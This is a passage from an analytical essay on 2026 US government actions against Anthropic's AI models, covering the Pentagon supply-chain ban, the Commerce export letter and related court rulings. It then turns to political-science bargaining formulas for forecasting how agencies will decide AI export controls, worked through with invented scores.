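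Bessent's position is harder to explain by his post. A Treasury Secretary has good reason to worry about software that could break into banks, and Bessent encouraged oversight of models and later pressed for tighter chip controls. But before Mythos, few people would have expected the Treasury to champion AI testing. His post explains his position only once the reader knows which danger came first, and Allison's critics complained about this kind of after-the-fact explanation.

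Clayton will provide a fairer test, because he has yet to make his recommendations. His job suggests a larger role for the intelligence agencies, but he may prefer a different approach because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private body that polices stockbrokers. The accord's plan for an industry standards body resembles that arrangement, and Curi reports that officials are counting on outside audits and reports to company boards, partly because of their consequences under securities law. The accord came out before Trump named Clayton to lead the force, so the standards body may not have been his idea.

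Kupor has said that the force may divide AI regulation among several agencies. Bargaining between the agencies would tend to produce that result, with the NSA keeping the hacking threshold and Commerce keeping its agreements with the companies. A recommendation in February to put all testing in one office would be good evidence that the President, or Clayton on his behalf, had overridden the other offices.

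## Orders aimed at one company's models: the Pentagon ban and the Commerce letter of 2026

While officials argued about who should test AI models, two departments issued orders against one developer, Anthropic. In February 2026 the Defense Department barred Anthropic from its work, saying it could not trust the company. Still, from April the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using an Anthropic model to look for weaknesses in American and foreign networks. In June the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models because officials thought them too dangerous to share.

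### Two conditions in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the relationship, mostly from undisputed facts. The Defense Department gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

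That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what the government could do with data about Americans. Pentagon officials thought Anthropic, a supplier, was trying to run its customer's operations. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that officials said Anthropic had first presented 25 pages of restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles.

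The Pentagon's best argument concerned emergencies. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated for the department, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want an operation to depend on a supplier answering the phone. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, makes the related argument that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. The weakness in the Pentagon's argument is that the restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

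On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the department later narrowed this ban to work on defence contracts.

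The label comes from a 2010 law that lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The department's rules require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The only reasoning in the court record was in a four-page memo by Michael, who had spent three months negotiating with Anthropic. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

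The other agencies obeyed within days. Treasury, State, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs and several others cancelled or suspended their use of Claude by the end of the following week. Krasner would have expected this because the President gave the order himself, in public, and plainly cared about it.

### The NSA's exception

This unity lasted about six weeks. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, and later that month news organisations reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. The White House budget office was also working on rules that would let other agencies use it.

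The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that senior NSA officials argued that flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder to repair without Mythos. They were also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, and a recently departed official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon let the agency use Mythos on an "experimental" basis but forbade the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and writing code. When a reporter asked Michael in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favor, he answered, "not at the Department of War".

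A single planner could have wanted this combination, since a government that dislikes a supplier may still make an exception for a product it cannot replace. Trump ordered something similar on 5 June in a national security memorandum on AI. According to Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon*, he told agencies to end contracts with uncooperative AI companies but allowed waivers where national security required them. The NSA's exception is harder to reconcile with the reason Hegseth gave for the ban, because the agency was trusting the supposed saboteur with some of the department's most sensitive work.

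The ban also moved slowly, as Allison's organisational process model would predict. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. The department's chief information officer wrote a memo allowing 180 days from 6 March, then reissued it on 2 April with a new 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared the two memos and found one other important change: the later one no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Air Force then took seven weeks to pass on the instruction in an order less than a page long. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, 132 days after Hegseth's announcement, and gave them until 1 September.

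In mid-July the Air Force sent a similar letter to many of the largest military contractors, warning that failure to comply would put all their Pentagon business at risk. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they did not need to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary, and the Air Force warned contractors that it might change again depending on the lawsuits. The Air Force probably retreated because of the litigation and the difficulty of finding every program with a component that relies on Anthropic's software; no rival department had forced it to.

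### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California case concerned the 2010 law, and the Washington, D.C., case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the statute. By then the government had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, so the main remaining issue was trust. Lin thought that Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential, and the government's eagerness to work with Mythos, were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She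 accepted that the department could buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work that the department thought the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered, but it could train the next one to refuse such work. The department tests each new model before approving it, and Lin had noted that the government did not explain in the record why those tests would miss tampering.

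The judges also differed over how far to trust the department. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that an unpredictable product from a supplier the government distrusted was enough of a risk. Judge Karen Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing and dissented in September.

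The Pentagon can therefore go on removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a base rate would also have to count the rulings for the executive that the full court left in place.

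### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for hacking. The main account of what followed is *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article that relies mostly on anonymous officials.

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, told the White House that there was a way around those safeguards. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked the company for feedback.

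By Friday morning the question had reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They and others met, then called Amodei. He spoke three times that afternoon to about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Kessler, the head of BIS, joined some of the calls. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees.

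The two sides describe that afternoon differently. The administration says that officials had checked a credible company's warning with the NSA and asked Amodei to withdraw the model while the two sides dealt with the problem, but that he would not commit to doing so. According to a reprint of the Politico article *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official said the letter was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, the former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly and hoped to see Fable back on sale soon.

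A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given only verbal evidence. The company read a report that it believed to be the basis of the letter, and concluded that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others, and that it did not think any developer could make safeguards perfect. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process that Congress had set in law.

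Both accounts agree on the main point, that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model that afternoon and it did not agree to do so. According to a person close to Anthropic, officials first asked for Amodei at about noon, and he was on the phone within an hour and a quarter, which left him about four hours before the letter came. That could have felt long to officials who thought hackers were already at work, and very short to a company deciding whether to recall its main product.

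The administration may also have had a second motive, concern about Chinese access to Mythos. The White House says it first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that officials did not raise Chinese access in the talks about Fable (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Both statements could be true, in which case the administration was already considering the letter before Jassy called.

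Anthropic could not tell foreign customers from American ones, so on Friday evening it switched off both models for everyone. The early version of Mythos that the NSA was using apparently kept working.

*Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) reports that Trump brought Lutnick further into the discussions over the weekend because Lutnick's department oversees exports. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. As G7 leaders gathered in France, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau responded to the restrictions by writing that a nation that depends on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

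On Friday 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original order until Tuesday 30 June, when Commerce lifted it. The administration gave no public explanation, and accounts differ on how complete the reversal was. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the government lifted the ban on foreigners, while S&P Global calls the reversal partial.

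### The law behind the letter

Commerce gave two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act covers interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers diversion to foreign military intelligence services.

Lawyers doubted both of Commerce's theories, that a model is itself controlled technology and that using one remotely is an export. Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights, as controlled technology. Under the definition of technology, the models would have to be necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not name one. The remote-use theory also conflicted with BIS's own opinions on cloud software, and the pending Remote Access Security Act cast some further doubt on it.

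The second ground fits the letter worst. Section 744.22 concerns the intelligence services of particular countries, but Lutnick's restriction applied to every foreigner, including British banks and Canadian students. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account in Canada, and that Anthropic had no way to check. Mayer Brown accepts that the danger from military intelligence services has some basis in the public record. But Commerce's argument better explains why officials wanted a worldwide ban than why the regulation would permit one.

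BIS could have followed a more regular process by using 0Y521, its temporary category for items not yet on the control list, to publish a control on any model above a stated level of hacking ability. Such a rule would have applied equally to all developers, but it would have taken longer to issue.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the letter, arguing in part that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated, even though it was suing the Pentagon at the time. The difference makes sense because the Pentagon had called its ban permanent, while Commerce could withdraw its letter at any time. Now that Commerce has withdrawn it, a judge may well decide there is nothing left to rule on. Commerce's legal theory would then remain untested in court, and the department could use it again.

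### Was this a fight between agencies?

Most of the people who decided on the letter came from outside the agencies that license exports. Bessent runs the Treasury, and Cairncross and Wiles work in the White House. Nobody is reported to have objected. Commerce signed the letter and provided the legal authority, and Kessler later told Congress that BIS had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. BIS may well have evaluated the risks, but it had about a day to do so. Knowing how Commerce, Defense, State and Energy vote on licences would have been almost no help in predicting that Friday's decision.

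This is strong evidence for Krasner's view that a president's circle decides the matters it cares about. The agencies still affected the form of the decision. If hackers could get around Fable's safeguards, American hackers could do so too, and a ban on foreigners would not have stopped them. Officials wanted the model withdrawn, but ten days earlier Trump had signed an order that created only a voluntary scheme. Commerce had an export control ready, so the restriction took that form, as Allison would have expected. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that the administration must have known that Anthropic would have to shut the model down completely, which would mean officials used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the model from everyone.

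The conflict view has more support in what different offices were doing at the same time.

| Office | Its dealings with Anthropic or AI exports in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defense Department | Removing Claude from its own and its contractors' systems |
| NSA, part of Defense | Using Mythos |
| BIS, part of Commerce | Requiring a licence for any foreigner to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 |
| CAISI, part of Commerce | Testing Anthropic's models before release, by agreement |
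| International Trade Administration, part of Commerce | Recruiting companies to sell American AI abroad |

Most of these contradictions are within a single department, so knowing Commerce's or Defense's position would not have predicted them. Some also disappear on closer inspection. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Trump's June memorandum forbade any company to cut off AI systems that the American military relies on, and that a week later the government made Anthropic cut off allies. That is hard on the allies, but the two actions are consistent if the government wants reliable access for itself and a veto over everyone else's.

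How long the contradictions lasted is mixed evidence for the conflict view. The contradiction between the voluntary scheme and the compulsory letter lasted 18 days, while the one between the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic and the NSA's reliance on it began in April and had not ended by August. Bullock said that the rest of the government was "quietly walking back" what the Pentagon had done, and that Trump had begun to speak more warmly of the company. But the day after Commerce's letter, Hegseth wrote that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". The ban began as a decision by the President and his Defense Secretary, and it seems to have survived mainly because the Secretary still wanted it.

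Some observers thought a grudge explained both orders. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first major AI project, accepted that there might be a real security concern but said the letter still looked like a vendetta against Anthropic and Amodei. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The best evidence for his denial is that OpenAI, a competitor, also limited a release at the government's request. On 26 June, the day of the second letter, it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government.

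The OpenAI release also supports the view that officials had a plan. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official said on 12 June that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Defenders of critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 first, and OpenAI's partners got GPT-5.6 first. Commerce lifted the ban after two and a half weeks, so a forecaster who believed the official would have come close to the right date.

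The damage the ban was doing could also explain the reversal. The Chinese developer Z.ai released a new model the day after the letter and advertised that people anywhere could download and run it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) treats this as a response to the ban. A company cannot build such a model in a day, so only the advertising can have been a response, though it may have been effective. The paper also argues that a ban on foreigners shuts most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the problem, because export law does not count naturalised citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons. Even so, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction after two weeks, which suggests officials had noticed the problem.

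### Asking instead of ordering

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration "extended the restrictions" to GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process for future models. A forecasting question about whether the government would restrict a second company's model by the end of June would resolve yes under the first description and no under the second.

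OpenAI had good reason to agree. Two weeks earlier, according to the administration, Anthropic had declined a request. By that evening it had lost its newest products worldwide, and after that Commerce did not need to threaten anybody. A request also lets officials avoid the doubts about section 4817 and the need to consult other departments. A customer like Legion would have little to sue over, since no order exists. The company can negotiate the terms and describe the result as cooperation. Outsiders learn of the restriction only if somebody announces it.

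The method depends on having a company to ask. In August the administration called in executives from the largest developers and told them that it would review new models but would exempt open models, which anyone can download and change. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy said the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. It makes more sense given the limits of the government's reach, because officials can call a company like OpenAI, but nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

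In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they believed posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks.

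The NSA got some of what it wanted. It was asking for more than officials had asked of OpenAI in June. A company can delay a product for a few weeks at a known cost, but a pause in research has no obvious end and would not bind researchers elsewhere. The agency also had less leverage than when it suggested changes to encryption products in the early 1990s. Back then, the company selling them knew that State would ask the NSA's opinion before granting a licence. The NSA cannot itself order a private company to stop research, so if it wants an order, it will probably have to persuade Commerce or the White House to issue one.

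## Predicting what is decided: from agency positions to an outcome

The NSA got only part of what it asked of OpenAI and Anthropic, as often happens in bargaining. Political scientists have formulas for estimating how much each side will get. These formulas use each player's position, salience and capability, expressed as numbers, and provide the weights that Halperin's forecast about Iran lacked.

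### Scoring the players

The forecaster first turns the question into a scale with a concrete policy at several points. If the question is how strictly the government will limit foreign use of AI models over the internet, 0 could mean no control, which is the status quo, and 100 a licence requirement for all foreign access. Then 10 might be voluntary testing before release, 50 a licence requirement for users in countries under an arms embargo, and 80 a licence requirement for everyone outside a few close allies. The forecaster has to judge the spacing, such as the 40 points between voluntary testing and the embargo licence, and any method that averages positions depends on it.

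A player's position, x, is the outcome it argues for. Drafts, testimony and its record on past licences are the best evidence.

Salience, s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily the player's leaders will drop other work for this issue. An agency whose secretary joins calls about the issue scores higher than one whose secretary sends a deputy.

Capability, c, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the player could move the outcome if everyone tried as hard as they could. It includes legal authority, expertise and access to the President. The forecaster should score it for the route officials are likely to use, since Defense has more power over a licence than over an is-informed letter.

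The player's weight is c times s, so a powerful department that is busy with other issues may have less weight than a weaker one that is focused entirely on this issue.

### One example with invented numbers

The four players below resemble the camps of 2026, but the numbers are invented and describe no real official's view.

| Player | Position x | Capability c | Salience s | Weight c × s | Weight × position |
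|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | 80 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 50.4 |
| Commerce | 50 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 24.0 |
| Treasury and chief of staff | 40 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 18.0 |
| Pro-industry aides | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| Total | | | | 2.12 | 98.0 |

The *compromise formula* takes the average position, with each player counted according to its weight:

O = sum(c × s × x) / sum(c × s) = 98.0 / 2.12 = 46

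This point minimises the players' total unhappiness if each player's unhappiness grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wanted. Squaring makes large disappointments count heavily, so the formula describes a group that avoids leaving any member far from what it wanted.

The *weighted median* is the position at which the weights, added up from one end of the scale, pass half the total. The total here is 2.12, so half is 1.06. The aides contribute 0.56, the Treasury and chief of staff bring the sum to 1.01, and Commerce takes it past 1.06, so the median is Commerce's position, 50. If the players voted on pairs of options with these weights, 50 would beat any alternative, so the median suits a committee that decides by majority.

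George Tsebelis, a political scientist, built a theory around *veto players*, meaning anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In his account, a change happens only if it brings policy closer to every veto player's position. The aides want 10 and the status quo is 0, so they gain from anything between 0 and 20 and lose from anything stricter. If all four players hold a veto, nothing above 20 can pass, however strongly the other three feel. The exact result depends on who writes the proposal. The security agencies would propose something just under 20, and the aides would propose 10.

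If Commerce can act alone, the result is Commerce's position, 50. That matches the median only because Commerce's position is the middle one.

Each calculation suits a different legal route. The median suits licence appeals, although each department there has one vote rather than a weight. The veto case fits a published rule approximately and a statute exactly. The case where Commerce acts alone fits an is-informed letter, unless the White House steps in. To predict an executive order, the forecaster needs the President's position, which isn't in the table.

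Changing one input at a time shows which scores are worth the most research.

| One change to the invented numbers | Compromise | Weighted median | Ceiling if all hold a veto | Commerce alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Aides lose interest (salience 0.7 to 0.3) | 53 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Aides accept more control (position 10 to 30) | 52 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Commerce softens (position 50 to 30) | 42 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
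| Treasury cares more (salience 0.5 to 0.65) | 46 | 40 | 20 | 50 |

No single change to a score moves the compromise by more than seven points, while switching from the veto rule to Commerce acting alone moves the result by at least 30. In this example, the decision route matters more than any one score except the position of the least willing veto holder, because the ceiling rises two points for every point that position rises. A small change can move the median by ten points or not at all.

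The outcome also depends on the starting point. Suppose a licence is already required for all foreign access, so the status quo is 100, and every player must agree to loosen it. The security agencies want 80, so they gain only from policies above 60. The control therefore ends up above 60, whereas the same players with the same positions would end up below 20 if they started with no control. This applies only where every player can veto repeal, as is nearly the case with a statute. Commerce, by contrast, could lift its June letter to Anthropic by itself.

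### The European test

US agencies rarely publish their positions, so researchers have tested these formulas mostly on the European Union, which passes hundreds of laws a year. The main test is in *The European Union Decides* (2006), a book edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. It covers 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

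The researchers interviewed experts, many of whom had taken part in the negotiations. For each issue, the experts placed the fifteen member states, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, judged how much the issue mattered to each, and gave the final outcome. Several teams then ran competing models on the same data. They mostly measured capability with the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a member's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

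Some of the models followed the legal procedure step by step, others ignored procedure and described informal bargaining, and a few combined the two. *Evidence with insight*, the book's concluding chapter (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), reports that the bargaining models predicted best and the procedural models worst, with the compromise formula the most accurate of all. Mixed models did worse the more procedure they included.

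It won with large errors, though. According to Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, its forecasts typically missed by 17 to 27 points out of 100, depending on the procedure. A plain average of the positions, with no information about power or salience, was just as accurate. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, reran several methods on the same 162 issues:

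| Method | Typical (median) miss | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by salience, equal power | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| Compromise formula with formal voting power | 14.0 | 23.7 |
| Median position | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's older model | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's newer model | 12.7 | 22.8 |

The gap between the two columns comes from a minority of forecasts that were badly wrong. Always guessing 50 would miss by 25 on average if outcomes were spread evenly over the scale. With an average miss of about 23, the outcome in the worked example could easily be 23 or 69 instead of 46, which is anything from slightly more than voluntary testing to a licence requirement for most of the world. The formula can show which way a change in the line-up pushes the result, but a company cannot use it to predict where a licensing threshold will fall.

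### Why averaging did well

Schneider and colleagues attribute the result mainly to how the EU works. Officials there prefer unanimity even when the law lets a majority win. Alliances also change from issue to issue, so a government outvoted today may be a needed ally next month. Each player makes concessions to those who care most and expects the same in return.

Another reason is that, as Achen showed, the compromise formula approximates the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction for negotiations that need everyone's consent. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over having no deal. The approximation is good when failure to agree would be much worse for everyone than any deal on the table.

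The invented example breaks that condition. If talks fail, the policy stays at 0, only ten points from what the aides want, so they lose little. The full Nash solution for the four players is about 15, not 46. A forecaster should therefore work out who benefits from deadlock before averaging positions. In the encryption dispute, the NSA benefited from deadlock in 1993 but no longer did by 1999.

Averaging may also have won partly because the data were rough. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, simulated 150 negotiations in which one side made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the procedural model was correct by construction. He then added random errors to the recorded positions and asked which model a researcher would prefer. The correct model beat the Nash solution in 77 per cent of simulations when the errors were about 4 points, but in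 less than 2 per cent when they were about 8 points. An average cancels out some of the errors in its inputs, while a procedural model can depend heavily on one player's position. In the worked example, the veto ceiling turns a 5-point error in the aides' position into a 10-point error in the forecast. Junge and Koenig (2007) likewise urged researchers to specify more carefully what each player wants.

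*Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2013) disputes this. It used simulated positions meant to resemble real ones more closely, and found that if a procedural model had been true, it would still have come first, even with large errors in the data. The disagreement matters for understanding how the EU works, but it matters less for forecasting, because an outsider's scores for US agencies will be rougher than those of experts who were in the room, and averaging tolerates rough scores under either account.

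The procedural models did poorly on European negotiations, but the route can still be decisive in Washington, as it was in the worked example. The same governments took part in every European negotiation, so the procedures differed mainly in the order of moves and the votes required. In Washington, a route can leave nearly everyone out, whereas no EU procedure in the test let one official impose a restriction by letter. Washington also lacks the EU's habit of unanimity, and its officials change jobs often, so they can rely less on promised favours than member states can. The European results support averaging the positions of the players who are actually involved, but give no reason to include players whom the route excludes.

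### Who has power, and newer data

Capability is the hardest of the three numbers to score. The European project asked 18 practitioners to rate the EU's main institutions from 0 to 100. Golub reports that their ratings ranged from 22 to 100 for the Commission under one procedure and from 0 to 75 for the Parliament under another. Formal votes aren't a reliable measure of capability either, because states with more votes got no closer to the outcomes they wanted than states with fewer, and Denmark did better than France.

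If the security agencies' capability in the worked example were as uncertain as the Commission's, anywhere from 0.22 to 1, the compromise would range from 38 to 50. The same uncertainty about Commerce's capability would move the compromise by only about one point, because Commerce's position is near the average. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study the players at the ends of the scale.

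Golub used evolutionary computing, a method that improves many trial solutions over repeated rounds, to search for the power scores that best fit the 162 outcomes. Some players turned out to be much stronger or weaker than their votes implied, and their strength varied greatly between procedures. He warns that this may point to fundamental problems with the formula or the data. A good fit also proves little, because scores chosen to match known outcomes usually fit them better than they predict new ones. For example, the formula gives the 30-day review period in the order Trump signed in June 2026 if the side that wanted 14 days had nearly four times the weight of the side that wanted 90, which may be true but could not have been known in May.

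*DEU IV*, a newer dataset, allows fresh tests. It covers 113 disputed issues from the European Parliament's 2019–2024 term, with positions taken from interviews with 119 experts and checked against documents. It records the positions of party groups as well as institutions, which is closer to the case of a Defense Department divided internally.

Language models might eventually replace some of the interviews. In *Legislative decision-making and changes in policy design in the European Union*, Haag trained one to identify the actors involved in each provision of more than 3,000 EU legal texts. This shows who has a role, but scoring what each actor wanted is harder.

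### Bueno de Mesquita's model

The best-known attempt to improve on an average is a computer model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University. It starts from the same three numbers and simulates bargaining between every pair of players.

Take players A and B. A first decides whether to challenge B to adopt A's position. B gives in with probability 1 − s, where s is B's salience, on the theory that those who care less resist less. If B resists, A wins with probability P, which depends on the support each side can expect from the others. The value to A of a challenge is:

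s × [P × win + (1 − P) × lose] + (1 − s) × win

In the invented example, the security agencies challenge the aides. Each other player backs the rival whose position is nearer its own, with a force equal to its weight times the difference between its distances from the two. Commerce is 30 points from the security agencies and 40 from the aides, so it gives the agencies 0.48 × 10 = 4.8. The Treasury and chief of staff together give the aides 4.5. Each rival also backs itself with its weight times the full distance between them, which adds 44.1 for the agencies and 39.2 for the aides. The agencies therefore have 48.9 of the total force of 92.6, which gives them a 53 per cent chance of winning a fight. The aides would resist with probability 0.7 and otherwise give way, so the challenge succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.53, or about 67 per cent.

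A compares this with the value of leaving B alone, in which case B might drift towards the median anyway. The program does the calculation for every pair, from both sides. Some pairs fight, some compromise, and in others one player gives way. Each player then moves to the best offer that another player can enforce, and the next round starts from the new positions. The newer version adds a fourth input, resolve, which is how strongly a player prefers holding firm to reaching any agreement. It also lets players learn during the game whether their opponents are bluffing.

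The CIA tested the older version, and Stanley Feder, a former analyst there, reported that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. A Hoover Institution article quotes him as saying that the agency made the forecasts before the events, on "scores of issues". Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of cases at more than 1,700. He admits that it is unclear what 90 per cent means, because most of the assessments don't specify how accuracy was measured.

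Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Feder had distinguished roughly right forecasts from exactly right ones. He said the model was exactly right about 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and that when the two disagreed, the model was right. If so, the model added something to what the analysts knew. But the main evidence is one former official's account of tests that outsiders cannot rerun.

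On the European data, which are open to outsiders, the older model did worse than an average of the actors' positions. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is too cooperative to be a fair test of a model about coercion. He therefore looked at the 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on, where he expected harder bargaining. The newer model's average error there was 16.9 points, against 19.4 for the salience-weighted average. On nine further issues with actual data on resolve, the errors were 8.9 and 11.8. The newer model did better on both subsets, but the improvements are small, the cases are few, and he chose the subsets himself. An earlier and smaller European trial had also favoured his older model, a result that Schneider and colleagues attributed to chance after the larger sample became available.

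Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the code, so other researchers have had to rebuild the model from his publications. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, of Australia's defence research organisation, tried in 2011. *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's Group Decision Model* describes errors and gaps in the published versions, and notation that changes from paper to paper. The researchers tested their reconstruction on his 1994 example, in which ten European countries wanted to wait between 4 and 10 years before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars.

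Their version placed every country they could compare in the same region as his charts did, assuming he had labelled one chart with the wrong country. His published forecast was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks went on longer, and the governments settled on 8.83. The compromise formula gives 7.4 years when applied to the scores in his table, and the weighted median is 7. The simulation clearly beat both simple methods in this case, but he already knew the outcome when he published the forecast.

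The reconstruction also showed how fragile the forecast was. The median was 8.4 after one round and 9.9 for the next four, then fell to 7.4 and rose to 8.8 and 9.6. It never settled, so the forecast depended on when the user stopped the program. It also depended on an arbitrary number, the probability that a player left alone will stay where it is. Raising that number from 0.5 to 1 changed whether the model predicted that some countries would fight or give way. When Scholz and colleagues tried his 1997 example, their results were very different from his. They may have misread the model, but the risk of misreading it is also a reason for an outsider not to rely on it. They concluded that it was too early to build on the model.

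The simple formulas are the better choice for predicting US controls on AI. A simulation might be more accurate with good inputs, but it needs more information about each agency, and nobody outside the government can reliably score an official's resolve.

### Where the method breaks

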